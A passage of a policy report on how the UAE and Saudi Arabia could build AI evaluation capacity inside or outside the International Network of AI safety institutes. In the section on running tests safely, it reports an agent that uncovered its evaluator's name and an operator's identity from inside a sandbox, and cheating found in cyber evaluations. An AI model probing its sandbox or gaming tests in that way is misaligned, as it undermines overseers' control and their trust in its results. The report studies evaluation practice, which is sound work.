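To set its objective, the team starts from the French advice and asks what its government will decide. A ministry might want to know whether it can host the model without extra safeguards. The team can't measure how much the model would help a real attacker, because that would take a study with human participants. Instead, it measures how many practice cybersecurity tasks the model can complete when the instructions are in Arabic.

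NAAIMES recommends separating the components of a skill so that one doesn't distort the measurement of another. A model might fail a task because it is bad at cybersecurity or because it misunderstood the Arabic, so the team decides to run each task in English too. The team needs no restricted data at this step, but it does need someone who knows which attacks the country faces. The country's national cybersecurity agency is a more likely source of that knowledge than the Network.

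The benchmarks include public cybersecurity tasks, and the network's members published which ones they used in their joint exercise on agents. Much of this material is in English, so people who know both Arabic and cybersecurity have to translate the instructions, and others have to check that the translated tasks are as hard as the originals.

Translation doesn't solve the problem of leaked questions, since a model that has memorised the solution to an English task may still recognise the task in Arabic. The team can write some new tasks and keep them private, but it can't get the unpublished questions that institutes may hold. NIST has begun testing models on data that their developers haven't seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will focus at first on models that process images as well as text.

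A Gulf team would also have trouble testing how well models carry out long attacks. AISI has run seven models on two custom-built "cyber ranges", practice networks where a model must carry out many steps in a row. The Gulf team would probably have to build its own ranges.

**Elicitation.** The team now tunes its prompts and settings. If it tunes them on the tasks used for the final score, it may find settings that work only on those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: a few (perhaps two to five) for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

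Suppose the team has 200 tasks. It might use 4 for exploring, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final score. If the model completes about half of the 49, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 49) ≈ 0.14

That margin is too wide to tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one. The members say their percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. If the team tuned on 50 tasks and kept 146 for the final test, the margin would fall to about 8 points. The team should also keep both language versions of a task in the same set, or it would already have seen some of the final tasks.

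The token budget also matters. Doubling it barely helped in the 2025 joint exercise, but AISI has since reported that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A team that had read only the joint exercise might set the budget too low. AISI's later report is also public, so a team outside the Network could still read it.

Refusals are harder to deal with, because a model that can do a task may look incapable if it refuses. The team can reword its requests and, because it has the weights, train the model further. It has to record what it tried and whether the safeguards were on. The team doesn't have any jailbreak methods that the institutes keep among themselves, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than the team does. This is probably the most serious limit in the example, because the error would make the model look safer than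 it is.

Inspect can run model-written code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers. The team starts with a few tasks, checks the logs, and adds more tasks once everything works.

Running the tests safely takes more than installing the software. In 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the operators. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Gulf team can cut off internet access and search the transcripts for shortcuts, as the Network's members advise, and learn from AISI's published account of its July 2026 accident. But it has to build its own monitoring and staff it with people who know how to respond when an agent does something unexpected.

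A simple program can score capture-the-flag tasks in any language, which mostly avoids the problem of AI graders misjudging Arabic. The problem remains if the team also wants to grade written answers or detect refusals automatically.

Public tools can help with the rest. AISI has released Inspect Scout for analysing transcripts, and optstop, which saves computing power by ending runs whose results are already precise enough. The NIST publication AI 800-3 recommends a statistical method for estimating uncertainty and illustrates it with 22 models and three benchmarks.

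To report its results, the team can follow the third part of NIST's draft and the Canadian advice on selective disclosure. It still has to explain what the score means, such as whether a model that completes 40% of the tasks is dangerous. The Network's guidance doesn't cover interpretation, so the team needs something to compare the score with.

One option is to run an open model with known cyber capabilities through the same tasks. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the Arabic-capable model did much worse than GLM-5.2 in both languages, the ministry would have some reason to worry less.

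Then the team needs somebody to check its work, especially the Arabic scores. A member could ask another institute to repeat the test. A non-member would have to publish its code and hope that somebody ran it, or pay a testing company. In a Singapore pilot, AI Verify Foundation (2025) matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, so a market for this work exists. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could also repeat each other's Arabic tests, which would be more useful than asking a member with few Arabic speakers.

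### Can a team learn this from documents?

The example holds only if the team is competent, and documents alone may not make it competent. AISI describes much of the work behind serious evaluation as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team". AISI published the Playbook partly to fix this, but presents it as a snapshot of current practice that it will keep updating. A team that copied it would still have to work out for itself why a run had failed.

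Institutes seem to think that working together directly helps. The British and American institutes' agreement of April 2024 also provided for "expert talent transfers". Besides the Anthropic model, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. The British institute started working with France's Inria in February 2024, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with the Australian institute.

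But most of this evidence concerns deals between two governments. The agreement between the UK and the US came before the Network existed, and there is no known Network-wide scheme for exchanging staff. An agreement to allow transfers also doesn't prove that anyone moved. The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026, although Germany has no seat of its own in the Network. A Gulf state could seek a similar arrangement with the UK without joining, though the UK might not agree.

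The Network's meetings probably pass on some practical skill too. In San Diego its members held technical workshops. In Seoul they demonstrated tools, including the Playbook, and discussed the difficulties they had in testing agents. The published accounts of these discussions are short summaries, so outsiders miss whatever people said about their failed attempts. But some outsiders attend, so a Gulf team might be able to get an invitation.

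Some of the best evidence for this view comes from organisations that became good at testing without a seat in the network. METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, gave up its internal software after trying Inspect for three months, and said some of the features would have taken it months to build. Both already had experienced staff, so their success doesn't prove that a new laboratory could do the same, but it suggests that membership matters less than hiring good people.

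France's experience also supports this view. By the time INESIA joined the Network, LNE, which is now part of INESIA, had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). It evidently gained most of this experience without the Network's help, and the UAE or Saudi Arabia could also gain experience by testing many systems.

Much of what a Gulf team needs to know is also local. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators find experts in the field where a system will operate, know the laws that apply to it, and create test data that resembles what its users would write. British testers couldn't provide much of this for a Saudi hospital or an Emirati court. They could probably help more with running agents safely and judging whether a surprising result was an error.

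The delay before publication also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The members took twenty months to finish their first guidance, and their next best practices will focus particularly on agents, which the cybersecurity example depends on. Until those are published, outsiders can use NIST's draft, METR's protocol and other public work on agents, but they don't see the members' drafts. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If the new guidance takes another year, members will have had that year to apply what they learned while writing it, and some of it may be out of date by the time the Gulf laboratories read it.

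## The view that other forums and national testing serve the two states

The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, wants AI agents to run half of the federal government's operations within two years, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026). A government with that aim has to check a very large number of finished systems before officials rely on them, and has less use for early tests of an unreleased model's most dangerous capabilities. Saudi officials talk about attracting investment and having a say in international AI rules. One could reasonably argue that both states have other routes that suit these aims better than the Network does.

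The argument is fairly convincing for diplomacy, since the Network offers an audience of only ten members, but less so for testing. A substitute for the Network's joint work must give a government methods for evaluating AI systems, and many international bodies offer only principles and useful contacts.

### The Emirati laboratory

The UAE's best candidate for national testing is its National AI Test and Validation Lab. The UAE Cyber Security Council, the American technology company Cisco and the software company Open Innovation AI announced the lab on 4 May 2026. According to the state news agency WAM (2026), the council governs the lab, which was already operating that day. Preparations had begun by April 2025, when Open Innovation AI (2025) announced a partnership with the council that included setting up "advanced Security Testing Labs".

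The laboratory serves federal and local government, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies in finance, health care, energy and telecommunications. It is also open to UAE-based AI developers, such as TII and G42, that want to show before going to market that their models and agents meet national requirements. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

The announcement lists six areas of assessment. Some of them are close to what the Network's members have tested together.

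| Area | What the laboratory checks | Overlap with the Network's joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Robustness and safety | Unclear, because "safety" could mean many things |
| Threat defence | Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) and jailbreaks | Close |
| Data integrity | Data leaks and privacy risks | Close |
| Supply-chain security | Whether someone has tampered with a model or its weights | None |
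| Agent autonomy | Risks from the tools an agent can use | Partial |
| Regulatory compliance | UAE rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity | None |

The laboratory also aims to check systems against four sets of international or American guidance:

- **ISO 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.
- **The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary American guidance on finding and handling AI risks.
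- **MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems.
- **The OWASP frameworks** list common security weaknesses in language-model applications and agents.

The first two are mostly about management. A company could follow ISO 42001 carefully and still deploy a model that helps users break into computers. ATLAS and the OWASP lists are closer to test methods, since they describe attacks to try, but the tester still has to write the attacks and decide how many failures are too many. All four are available to outsiders, so the UAE didn't need to join the Network to use them.

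The laboratory runs Open Innovation AI's security product and Cisco's AI Defense platform, which automate red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and checks against policy, according to Zawya's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco and Open Innovation AI establish national AI*. So this route supplies evaluation methods, but the UAE has bought them from these two companies instead of developing them with other governments.

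Automation matters because the partners want to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, and Abed Benaichouche, Open Innovation AI's chief executive, expects the total could reach hundreds of thousands. Even 20,000 a year would be about 55 every day. At that rate, people could read the transcripts for only a small sample of agents, though the Network's members recommend reading transcripts.

The speed is still an advantage for a government that plans to deploy so many agents, since quickly checking every system may prevent more trouble than carefully checking a few. But it depends on the automatic graders being right. AI graders were often too lenient in the Network's exercises, and WAM doesn't say whether the laboratory tests in Arabic.

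### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The laboratory mostly tests whether someone could attack an AI system, while government institutes that test frontier models also want to know whether someone could use a model to attack other people.

A hospital might bring the laboratory a chatbot that books appointments. The testers could check whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded document makes it reveal another patient's records. The British institute would be more interested in whether the model behind the chatbot could help an amateur break into the hospital's network or make a pathogen. The chatbot might pass the laboratory's test even though the model could help someone else do a lot of harm.

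None of the six areas explicitly covers help with biological or chemical weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or a model's ability to escape human oversight. "Robustness and safety" is broad enough to include them, and the laboratory may add such tests later. But they seem less likely given the laboratory's governing body, the UAE Cyber Security Council. The council's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* is about protecting AI systems from vulnerabilities and unauthorised access, and the laboratory probably checks systems against it.

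How much this gap matters depends on the model. The small Falcon models are unlikely to give anyone much help with a weapon. The UAE also uses the best closed models from abroad, and for those it can rely on what the British and American institutes publish. This is sensible and takes few resources, but the UAE can't ask those institutes to test for the risks that worry it most.

The certification mark is hard to judge so far because no certified systems, test results, failure rates or pass marks are publicly known. Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said the laboratory would help ensure that "every AI model and every AI agent" in the UAE's economy is secure. But the announcement doesn't mention any requirement to submit systems for testing, so developers with weak systems may choose not to submit them.

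The partners also call the assessment "independent". The label seems fair for a system from an unrelated developer, since neither the developer nor its customer runs the tests. It is less convincing when Cisco or Open Innovation AI supplied part of the system, because the laboratory would be using a supplier's product to check that supplier's work. To address this, the council could have another tester repeat a sample of the assessments. A Network member would be well suited to do it, but a private testing firm could too.

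### Al Bannai's case for independent checks

Faisal Al Bannai made a good argument for national testing on 6 October 2026, at the AI Everything summit in Abu Dhabi. He doesn't expect any country or company to slow down, so he thinks governments should focus on how they and independent bodies test models as the models become more capable. Khaleej Times reported that he called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology. He prefers such standards to regulations that a government writes once and leaves unchanged for years.

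He would set the level of scrutiny for an AI system by how it is used. A system that writes someone's email needs less checking than one that makes decisions in a hospital or controls traffic. This approach suits the Emirati laboratory because it tests particular systems for particular customers, whereas a frontier evaluation usually starts with a model whose eventual uses nobody knows.

Al Bannai also counts testing as part of sovereignty. He thinks a country needs to understand an AI system and be able to modify, test and develop it, not just own the intellectual property. A country that puts somebody else's model in a robot may get the job done without knowing the model's limits or dangerous edge cases. If it can't control the weights, he said, it is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box".

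By that standard the UAE is already partly a hostage, since it adopts closed foreign models alongside its own open ones. The laboratory can attack a closed model from the outside, but it can't retrain it or look inside. Joining the Network wouldn't change this, because developers withhold their weights from most governments, including Network members. The view holds up well on this point, since building open models at home does more than joining the Network would to provide the kind of control Al Bannai wants.

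Al Bannai's call for common benchmarks is harder to fit into a national approach. The UAE can set up independent reviews by itself, but a benchmark is only common if others use it too. He isn't reported to have said who should write the benchmarks or to have mentioned the Network, so his remarks are neither a request to join nor a rejection. But they describe a need that the Network's members are trying to meet for themselves and that a laboratory in Abu Dhabi can't meet alone.

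Al Bannai's own organisation, TII, is developing AgentGuard, which could be an early test of the principle. He described it as a layer of "circuit breakers" and filters that stop AI agents from doing things they shouldn't. He admitted that it wouldn't catch every failure but thinks it is better than nothing. If ministries use AgentGuard to control their agents, they will want to know how often it fails, and TII shouldn't be their only source for that information.

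The national laboratory could check it. TII answers to the Advanced Technology Research Council and the laboratory to the Cyber Security Council, so TII wouldn't be certifying its own product. But the UAE government would still own TII, run the laboratory and probably be the largest customer. A reviewer from outside the UAE would be more convincing, especially to a foreign buyer.

### Saudi Arabia's forums

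Saudi Arabia has taken a more diplomatic route by joining the OECD-hosted Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in February 2026, with SDAIA as its representative. The announcement came in New Delhi. Saudi officials expect membership to help attract global investment by highlighting the kingdom's regulatory environment, according to a Saudi Press Agency statement reported in *Saudi Arabia Joins Global AI Partnership to Expand Role in International Governance* (Werner, 2026).

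GPAI is much larger than the Network. Jawlah's *Saudi Arabia joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* says it includes 46 countries and calls Saudi Arabia the first Arab and Gulf member. If that is right, the UAE isn't a member, but no stronger source is known to confirm this.

GPAI members produce research and policy recommendations through expert groups and joint projects on subjects such as trustworthy AI, data governance and the social impact of AI. Some of this could help a government decide what to test for, but GPAI offers mostly principles and contacts, and Werner describes nothing like the Network's joint exercises.

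GPAI gives SDAIA useful contacts. Every Network member except Kenya also belongs to GPAI, so SDAIA now deals regularly with nine of the ten governments or bodies it would need to persuade if it wanted to join the Network or borrow a test set. The officials who attend GPAI meetings may not run evaluations themselves, but they can introduce SDAIA to the people who do.

The kingdom has also built a role in UNESCO, the UN agency that adopted a global recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Saudi Arabia set up the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh in 2023. In September 2026, SDAIA and ICAIRE co-hosted UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI there, the first time the forum had met in an Arab country. Arab News reported that ICAIRE had recently become a "category 2" centre, meaning it works with UNESCO but is not part of it. The centre's mandate is to strengthen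 research and capacity in AI ethics.

In 2025 Saudi Arabia completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which evaluates whether a country's laws, institutions and skills are ready for AI. It does not test AI models, so a good result does not indicate how safe ALLaM is.

Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, SDAIA's president, told the forum that countries need to "exchange tools and expertise" and put shared principles into practice. He also said that more than 1.2 million people had completed a national AI training programme and that Saudi Arabia had launched more than 40 academic programmes in data and AI. The training programme won't teach many of its participants to run a dangerous agent safely, but the academic programmes might produce some of the evaluators the kingdom would need.

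ICAIRE could turn this work into testing methods. The Network's exercises lack Arabic. ICAIRE is based in Riyadh and has a research mandate and UNESCO's contacts, so it could organise Arabic-speaking countries to write and check a shared set of safety tests. That would be more useful to Saudi Arabia than a minor part in an exercise run from London or Singapore. No such project is known. For now, the UNESCO route gives the kingdom principles, training and considerable standing, but nothing comparable to the Emirati laboratory.

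### A place on the scientific panel

Both states have had a small part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts of the first full edition, published in January 2025. Both states had a nominee on the panel, and Saudi Arabia's came from SDAIA.

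This is probably the forum closest to the Network in subject, because the writers discuss what evaluations can and can't reveal about a model's capabilities. A panel member sees the evidence early and can object to how the writers present it, though anyone can read the report once it is published. The writers review other people's research and don't run a shared testing programme. A nominee brings home a better understanding of the field and some contacts in it, but neither state gets test sets or practice in using them.

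### Agreements with the United States

A deal between two governments can supply testing methods. Before the Network existed, the American and British institutes agreed to develop evaluations together. The Gulf states' large AI deals with the United States could also supply such methods if they included testing.

Public descriptions of the deals mostly cover chips, data centres and investment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the deals could carry American ideas about transparency, accountability and security into the Gulf's digital infrastructure. It also found significant gaps in governance frameworks and oversight mechanisms, and recommended that the United States make both more formal. That work could produce testing rules, which would probably be American, since CSET sees the deals partly as a way for the United States to influence international AI standards.

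The UAE joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, in January 2026. At the group's second summit, in Washington that June, 35 countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché to the United States, writes that the signatories recommitted to policies that favour innovation, private research and development, and resilient supply chains. She doesn't mention testing models, but a trade official might well leave out a technical clause, so the omission is weak evidence that the statement doesn't contain one.

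She does describe one form of verification, G42's Common Operating Picture framework, which gives American partners continuous visibility over the US-made AI chips in the UAE. It can reassure the Americans about the hardware, but it doesn't evaluate the models that run on it.

The UAE is also investing in American AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI. An investor can get meetings with these companies, but there is no sign that the investments came with a right to test models before release. An investor that profits from a model's success also isn't an ideal judge of whether the company should release it.

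A Gulf government would need something more specific than a statement of shared values to get methods from the United States or another partner, such as France. It could ask an institute to run one agreed set of tests with its own staff, exchange the logs and repeat the work in Arabic. The UAE now has a laboratory that could represent it in such a project. Saudi Arabia would first have to assign the work to SDAIA or another body.

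### China's organisation

China has founded an organisation that is easier to join than the Network, at least on paper. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*.

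SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among them, though Oman is. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the Network.

The membership has since grown. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 on 10 November, without naming the newest. There is no known announcement that either Gulf state has joined, but because the count is now higher, the older list can't show whether either is a member.

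WAICO has some rules on membership and observers that the Network lacks, or at least hasn't published. SESEC reports that WAICO is supposed to be open to any state, and that its decision-making Council may grant observer status to governments that don't join. The UAE or Saudi Arabia could ask to observe before committing to membership.

It is less clear that the two states would learn how to test a model. WAICO's first priority is to build members' AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. It also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. RCC, a regional communications body, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software to its functions. Any of this could eventually include evaluation methods. Unlike the Network, WAICO also has several Arabic-speaking members, including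 Algeria, Sudan and Oman, that might want Arabic tests.

But WAICO is still getting started. China's legislature ratified the agreement only on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes describes China as the first founding member to approve it. Preparations for full operation were still under way on 10 November, and there are no known shared WAICO tests. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, and asks whether they will shape the organisation together or adopt Chinese-led standards. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be among the better-equipped members, so they might have more influence there than in the Network, but they would have fewer experienced testers to learn from.

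Joining WAICO could strain the two states' relations with the United States. CSET says the American deals are partly meant to align Gulf infrastructure with US technology instead of Chinese alternatives. Neither Gulf government is known to have given this as a reason for staying out of WAICO. Kenya shows that a country can belong to both WAICO and the International Network, though unlike the UAE, it has no five-gigawatt AI campus under construction with American companies.

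## Whether membership would build capacity and whether members would want them

Kenya and Australia joined the Network in November 2024, before either had an AI safety institute. If membership taught them to test AI systems, the UAE and Saudi Arabia may be missing something they need. If it only let them use skills they already had, membership would do less for a government with few testers. The ten members would also have to want the two states to join, and some of their likely reasons for hesitating changed in 2026.

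### Kenya's record

Philip Thigo, whom President William Ruto had appointed special envoy on technology that March, represented Kenya at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku calls what followed a "masterclass" in positioning and thinks other African countries should copy it.

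That is praise for Kenya's diplomacy, and diplomats seem to lead much of its AI work abroad. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) points out that Kenya makes its AI partnerships through the foreign ministry, not the technology ministry. No staff numbers or budget for a Kenyan testing body are publicly known. The 152 billion shillings reported in The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* are for the whole national AI plan.

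Kenya's role in the joint exercises grew during 2025. Kenya handled Kiswahili in the multilingual exercise. In the later exercise on agents, it wrote its ten fraud tasks, translated the test material, checked the results and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. Only one other institute that wasn't leading a strand wrote new tasks, according to a 2026 study of evaluation resources by Adan and colleagues. Reading test records is a skill any new team needs, so this is a small sign that taking part builds capacity, though Kenya may have done more simply because the second exercise offered more to do.

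Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in that exercise as "minimal" and classify the arrangement as "extractive collaboration". That seems a little harsh, since Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors. But the records don't show that Kenya could start another run by itself. The study calls the participant "Kenya AISI", although there is no clear public record that Kenya set up an institute.

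Kenya was still looking for help with testing in September 2026. On the 22nd, it signed a declaration with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, covering AI safety and evaluation, skills, research and public services. One aim is to strengthen Kenya's capacity to take part in evaluating new technologies, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. iAfrica reports that the two sides announced no funding, computing power, tools or timeline. Kenya's national AI policy was still a draft, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

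Kenya's seat in the Network may have helped it get this agreement. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for Anthropic, was director of the American AI Safety Institute when Kenya joined the Network. But Kenya has also been dealing with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies, so it might have reached Anthropic anyway. A drawback of the agreement is that Anthropic would be helping to train people who may later test its models.

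AI safety has also risen on Kenya's diplomatic agenda. Thigo said discussions gained momentum after Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a dedicated session on it at a summit in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Access to presidents is valuable, but it doesn't build the skills needed to run evaluations.

### Australia and India

Australia also had no institute at the time, but it did more of the testing. It ran models in both exercises, and research groups and companies that already had the skills did much of the work. In 2024, CSIS had suggested that Kenya and Australia might contribute in more specialised ways while the American, British and Singaporean institutes took on greater responsibilities, but this described Kenya's role better than Australia's.

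Australia had an institute by May 2026, when the British institute agreed to share research findings with it. Membership may have encouraged the government to set one up. But Australia had already backed such institutes at Seoul, so it might have set one up without joining.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch, but is not a member. Vij and colleagues don't list it as a participant in the multilingual exercise, and Seah and colleagues don't list it for the exercise on agents, even though both exercises covered Indian languages. Having an institute evidently doesn't guarantee membership. As with the Gulf states, there is no known record of India applying or being turned down.

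| | Kenya | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat in the Network | Since November 2024 | Since November 2024 | None |
| AI safety institute | None clearly on record | In place by May 2026 | Announced in January 2025 |
| Part in the multilingual exercise | Handled Kiswahili | Repeated tests in Mandarin | None |
| Part in the exercise on agents | Wrote tasks, translated, checked results, analysed records | Helped run the cybersecurity tests | None |
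| Documented model runs in these exercises | None | In both | None |

Staff and budgets are harder to compare because no known figures cover all three countries both before and after the launch. There is also too little public evidence about tests each country has run by itself.

Three cases can disprove a firm rule but are too few to measure an average effect. Kenya's record suggests that membership doesn't reliably produce a team that can run its own tests. Australia's suggests that a country without an institute can contribute fully if its researchers are good enough. Neither record shows how the country would have done outside the Network.

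The countries that joined may also have had advantages before they became members. Kenya had a technology envoy, and Australia already belonged to the group of governments that cooperated on AI safety. If either country now tests AI well, those advantages might explain it better than membership does.

The UAE looks more like Australia than Kenya. TII's researchers build models and the national laboratory already tests AI systems, so an Emirati team could probably run models in a joint exercise from the start. Saudi Arabia is harder to classify, because SDAIA has built a model but no Saudi body is as clearly responsible for testing. Membership would probably help the UAE sooner, although the UAE also needs it less.

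Following several governments over time would give better evidence. Each government's team could run the same public benchmark on the same open model before joining and again two years later. An error as large as the one in Singapore's first maths score would be easy to measure. Germany, which intends to join, could run the tests before and after, and India could run the same tests as a non-member for comparison. If new members' errors fell much faster than those of similar outsiders, membership would probably be part of the reason. It would also help to know whether Kenya runs a model itself in the next exercise.

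### The case for a small group

CSIS argued in 2024 that the Network should be open to more countries, but worried that a larger group would be less nimble and find it harder to reach consensus. Even a country with similar values might know too little to contribute, which would make joint work harder for the other members. CSIS suggested that the Network could require applicants to show a minimum of expertise and capacity. The UAE might pass such a test today, although Kenya, which is already a member, might have failed it when it joined.

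For countries without enough expertise, CSIS proposed that the network partner with other organisations, including the Global Partnership on AI. Saudi Arabia has since joined that group, so it could benefit from such a partnership without a seat in the network, though none is known to exist.

Adan and colleagues were more worried about security when they wrote about the Network in 2024. New members might have weaker cybersecurity, and existing members might not want to work closely with countries they saw as rivals. They thought it might be best for institutes to share methods for national security tests only with partners that already exchange intelligence and can protect the material.

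Adding the UAE and Saudi Arabia would also increase the membership from ten to twelve and the number of pairs of members from 45 to 66. Both governments in every pair have to trust each other before all members can share everything. But the ten don't share everything now, and some have much closer intelligence ties than others, so they need a way to restrict the most sensitive material whether or not the Gulf states join.

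The objection that new members would slow the network down seems weaker. The existing members were slow to finish their first guidance even without newcomers, and new members wouldn't necessarily slow down projects they take no part in.

Different mandates could be a bigger problem. CSIS found that most members planned to perform the same seven functions, including technical research, testing and publishing guidance, and that only the EU would also regulate. The Emirati laboratory mainly checks whether AI systems can withstand attacks, so its work overlaps only partly with the members' work. SDAIA's mandate differs more, since it also promotes AI and has developed a model.

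### The case for a wider one

Adan and colleagues still favoured expansion, as long as the Network had tiers of membership. They argued that no country is immune to unsafe AI and that new members could bring money, staff and facilities. A wider group might also notice risks that the current one misses, and its members would be less likely to have conflicting rules.

They also wanted the Network to include near-frontier developers such as the UAE, but this argument is somewhat weaker now that TII has moved towards smaller models. The members' institutes can also test the Falcon models without Emirati help, because anyone can download them.

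The two states could offer the Network computing power. Nobody is known to have argued for admitting them on this ground, but the growth of data centres in the Gulf makes the argument a natural one. Eight American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). As these companies run more of their models there, the American and British institutes will have more reason to want a competent partner in the country. A Gulf government could also lend computing time for long tests of AI agents. But it could help in both ways without joining the Network, so the argument supports cooperation more than membership.

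Arabic-language testing is a better reason to admit the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Current members could hire Arabic speakers, but they would still need people who know how a hospital in Riyadh or a ministry in Abu Dhabi uses a system. Orembo (2026), who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, makes a similar argument about Africa in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. In her view, international safety work concentrates on what powerful models can do and neglects more ordinary failures, such as those of a medical translation model that nobody tested in the patient's language.

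Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate made the related complaint at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Widening the Network would partly address this. But Kenya has been a member from the start, and Orembo still thinks the agenda misses African problems. Admitting the UAE and Saudi Arabia might likewise add Arabic to the tests without changing what the Network tests for.

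A trial could show whether current members would gain from admitting the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Adan and colleagues suggested temporary project groups for working with outsiders, since any difficulties would end with the project. The members could run an Arabic exercise in which Emirati and Saudi teams write the prompts and a current member repeats their tests. This would show whether the two teams found weaknesses that others had missed, met their deadlines and protected the material. Such evidence would be much more useful than general arguments about the Network's size.

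### G42's Chinese ties

Some members might worry that restricted test material would reach China through Abu Dhabi. G42 used to have Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It gave up both in 2024, according to *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape.

The divestment doesn't fully answer the concern. G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan oversees. He is also G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, so the transfer may have left him largely in control of those investments.

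However, G42 wouldn't hold the UAE's seat. Its past matters most if its staff would work for the testing body or have access to that body's computers. An outside security audit of the body would be better evidence on this than G42's assurances. Saudi Arabia would need a similar check, since CSET writes that China has made inroads in the region and cites Huawei's cloud service in the kingdom.

G42 may not remain an Emirati company. The US Commerce Department lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether G42 could meet it by incorporating in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. Bloomberg reported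 in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

If G42 moved to the United States, its "home government" under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments would be the US government. This would affect testing, because a Network member would become the natural recipient of G42's information. The Emirati government might also have less say over the company.

### Chips and export controls

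The United States has become much more willing to send the UAE sensitive technology. On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department removed the country from two lists that reflect concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5, a group of close partners. Emirati government agencies, presumably including any government testing body, can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Most other Emirati buyers still need one.

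The UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*. Kenya and Singapore, which are both members of the Network, are also outside those regimes, so neither can be in the group. The UAE therefore has a more favourable status than they do for many military and dual-use goods. This advantage doesn't extend to chips, because the department still enforces licence requirements for most Emirati companies that it doesn't enforce for most countries. Saudi Arabia isn't in the group.

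The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership, the UAE's support for American operations against Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of technology. These reasons had little to do with testing AI, though the last comes closest to the Network's concerns. But a government can keep track of chips and still be careless with test questions, which are much easier to copy.

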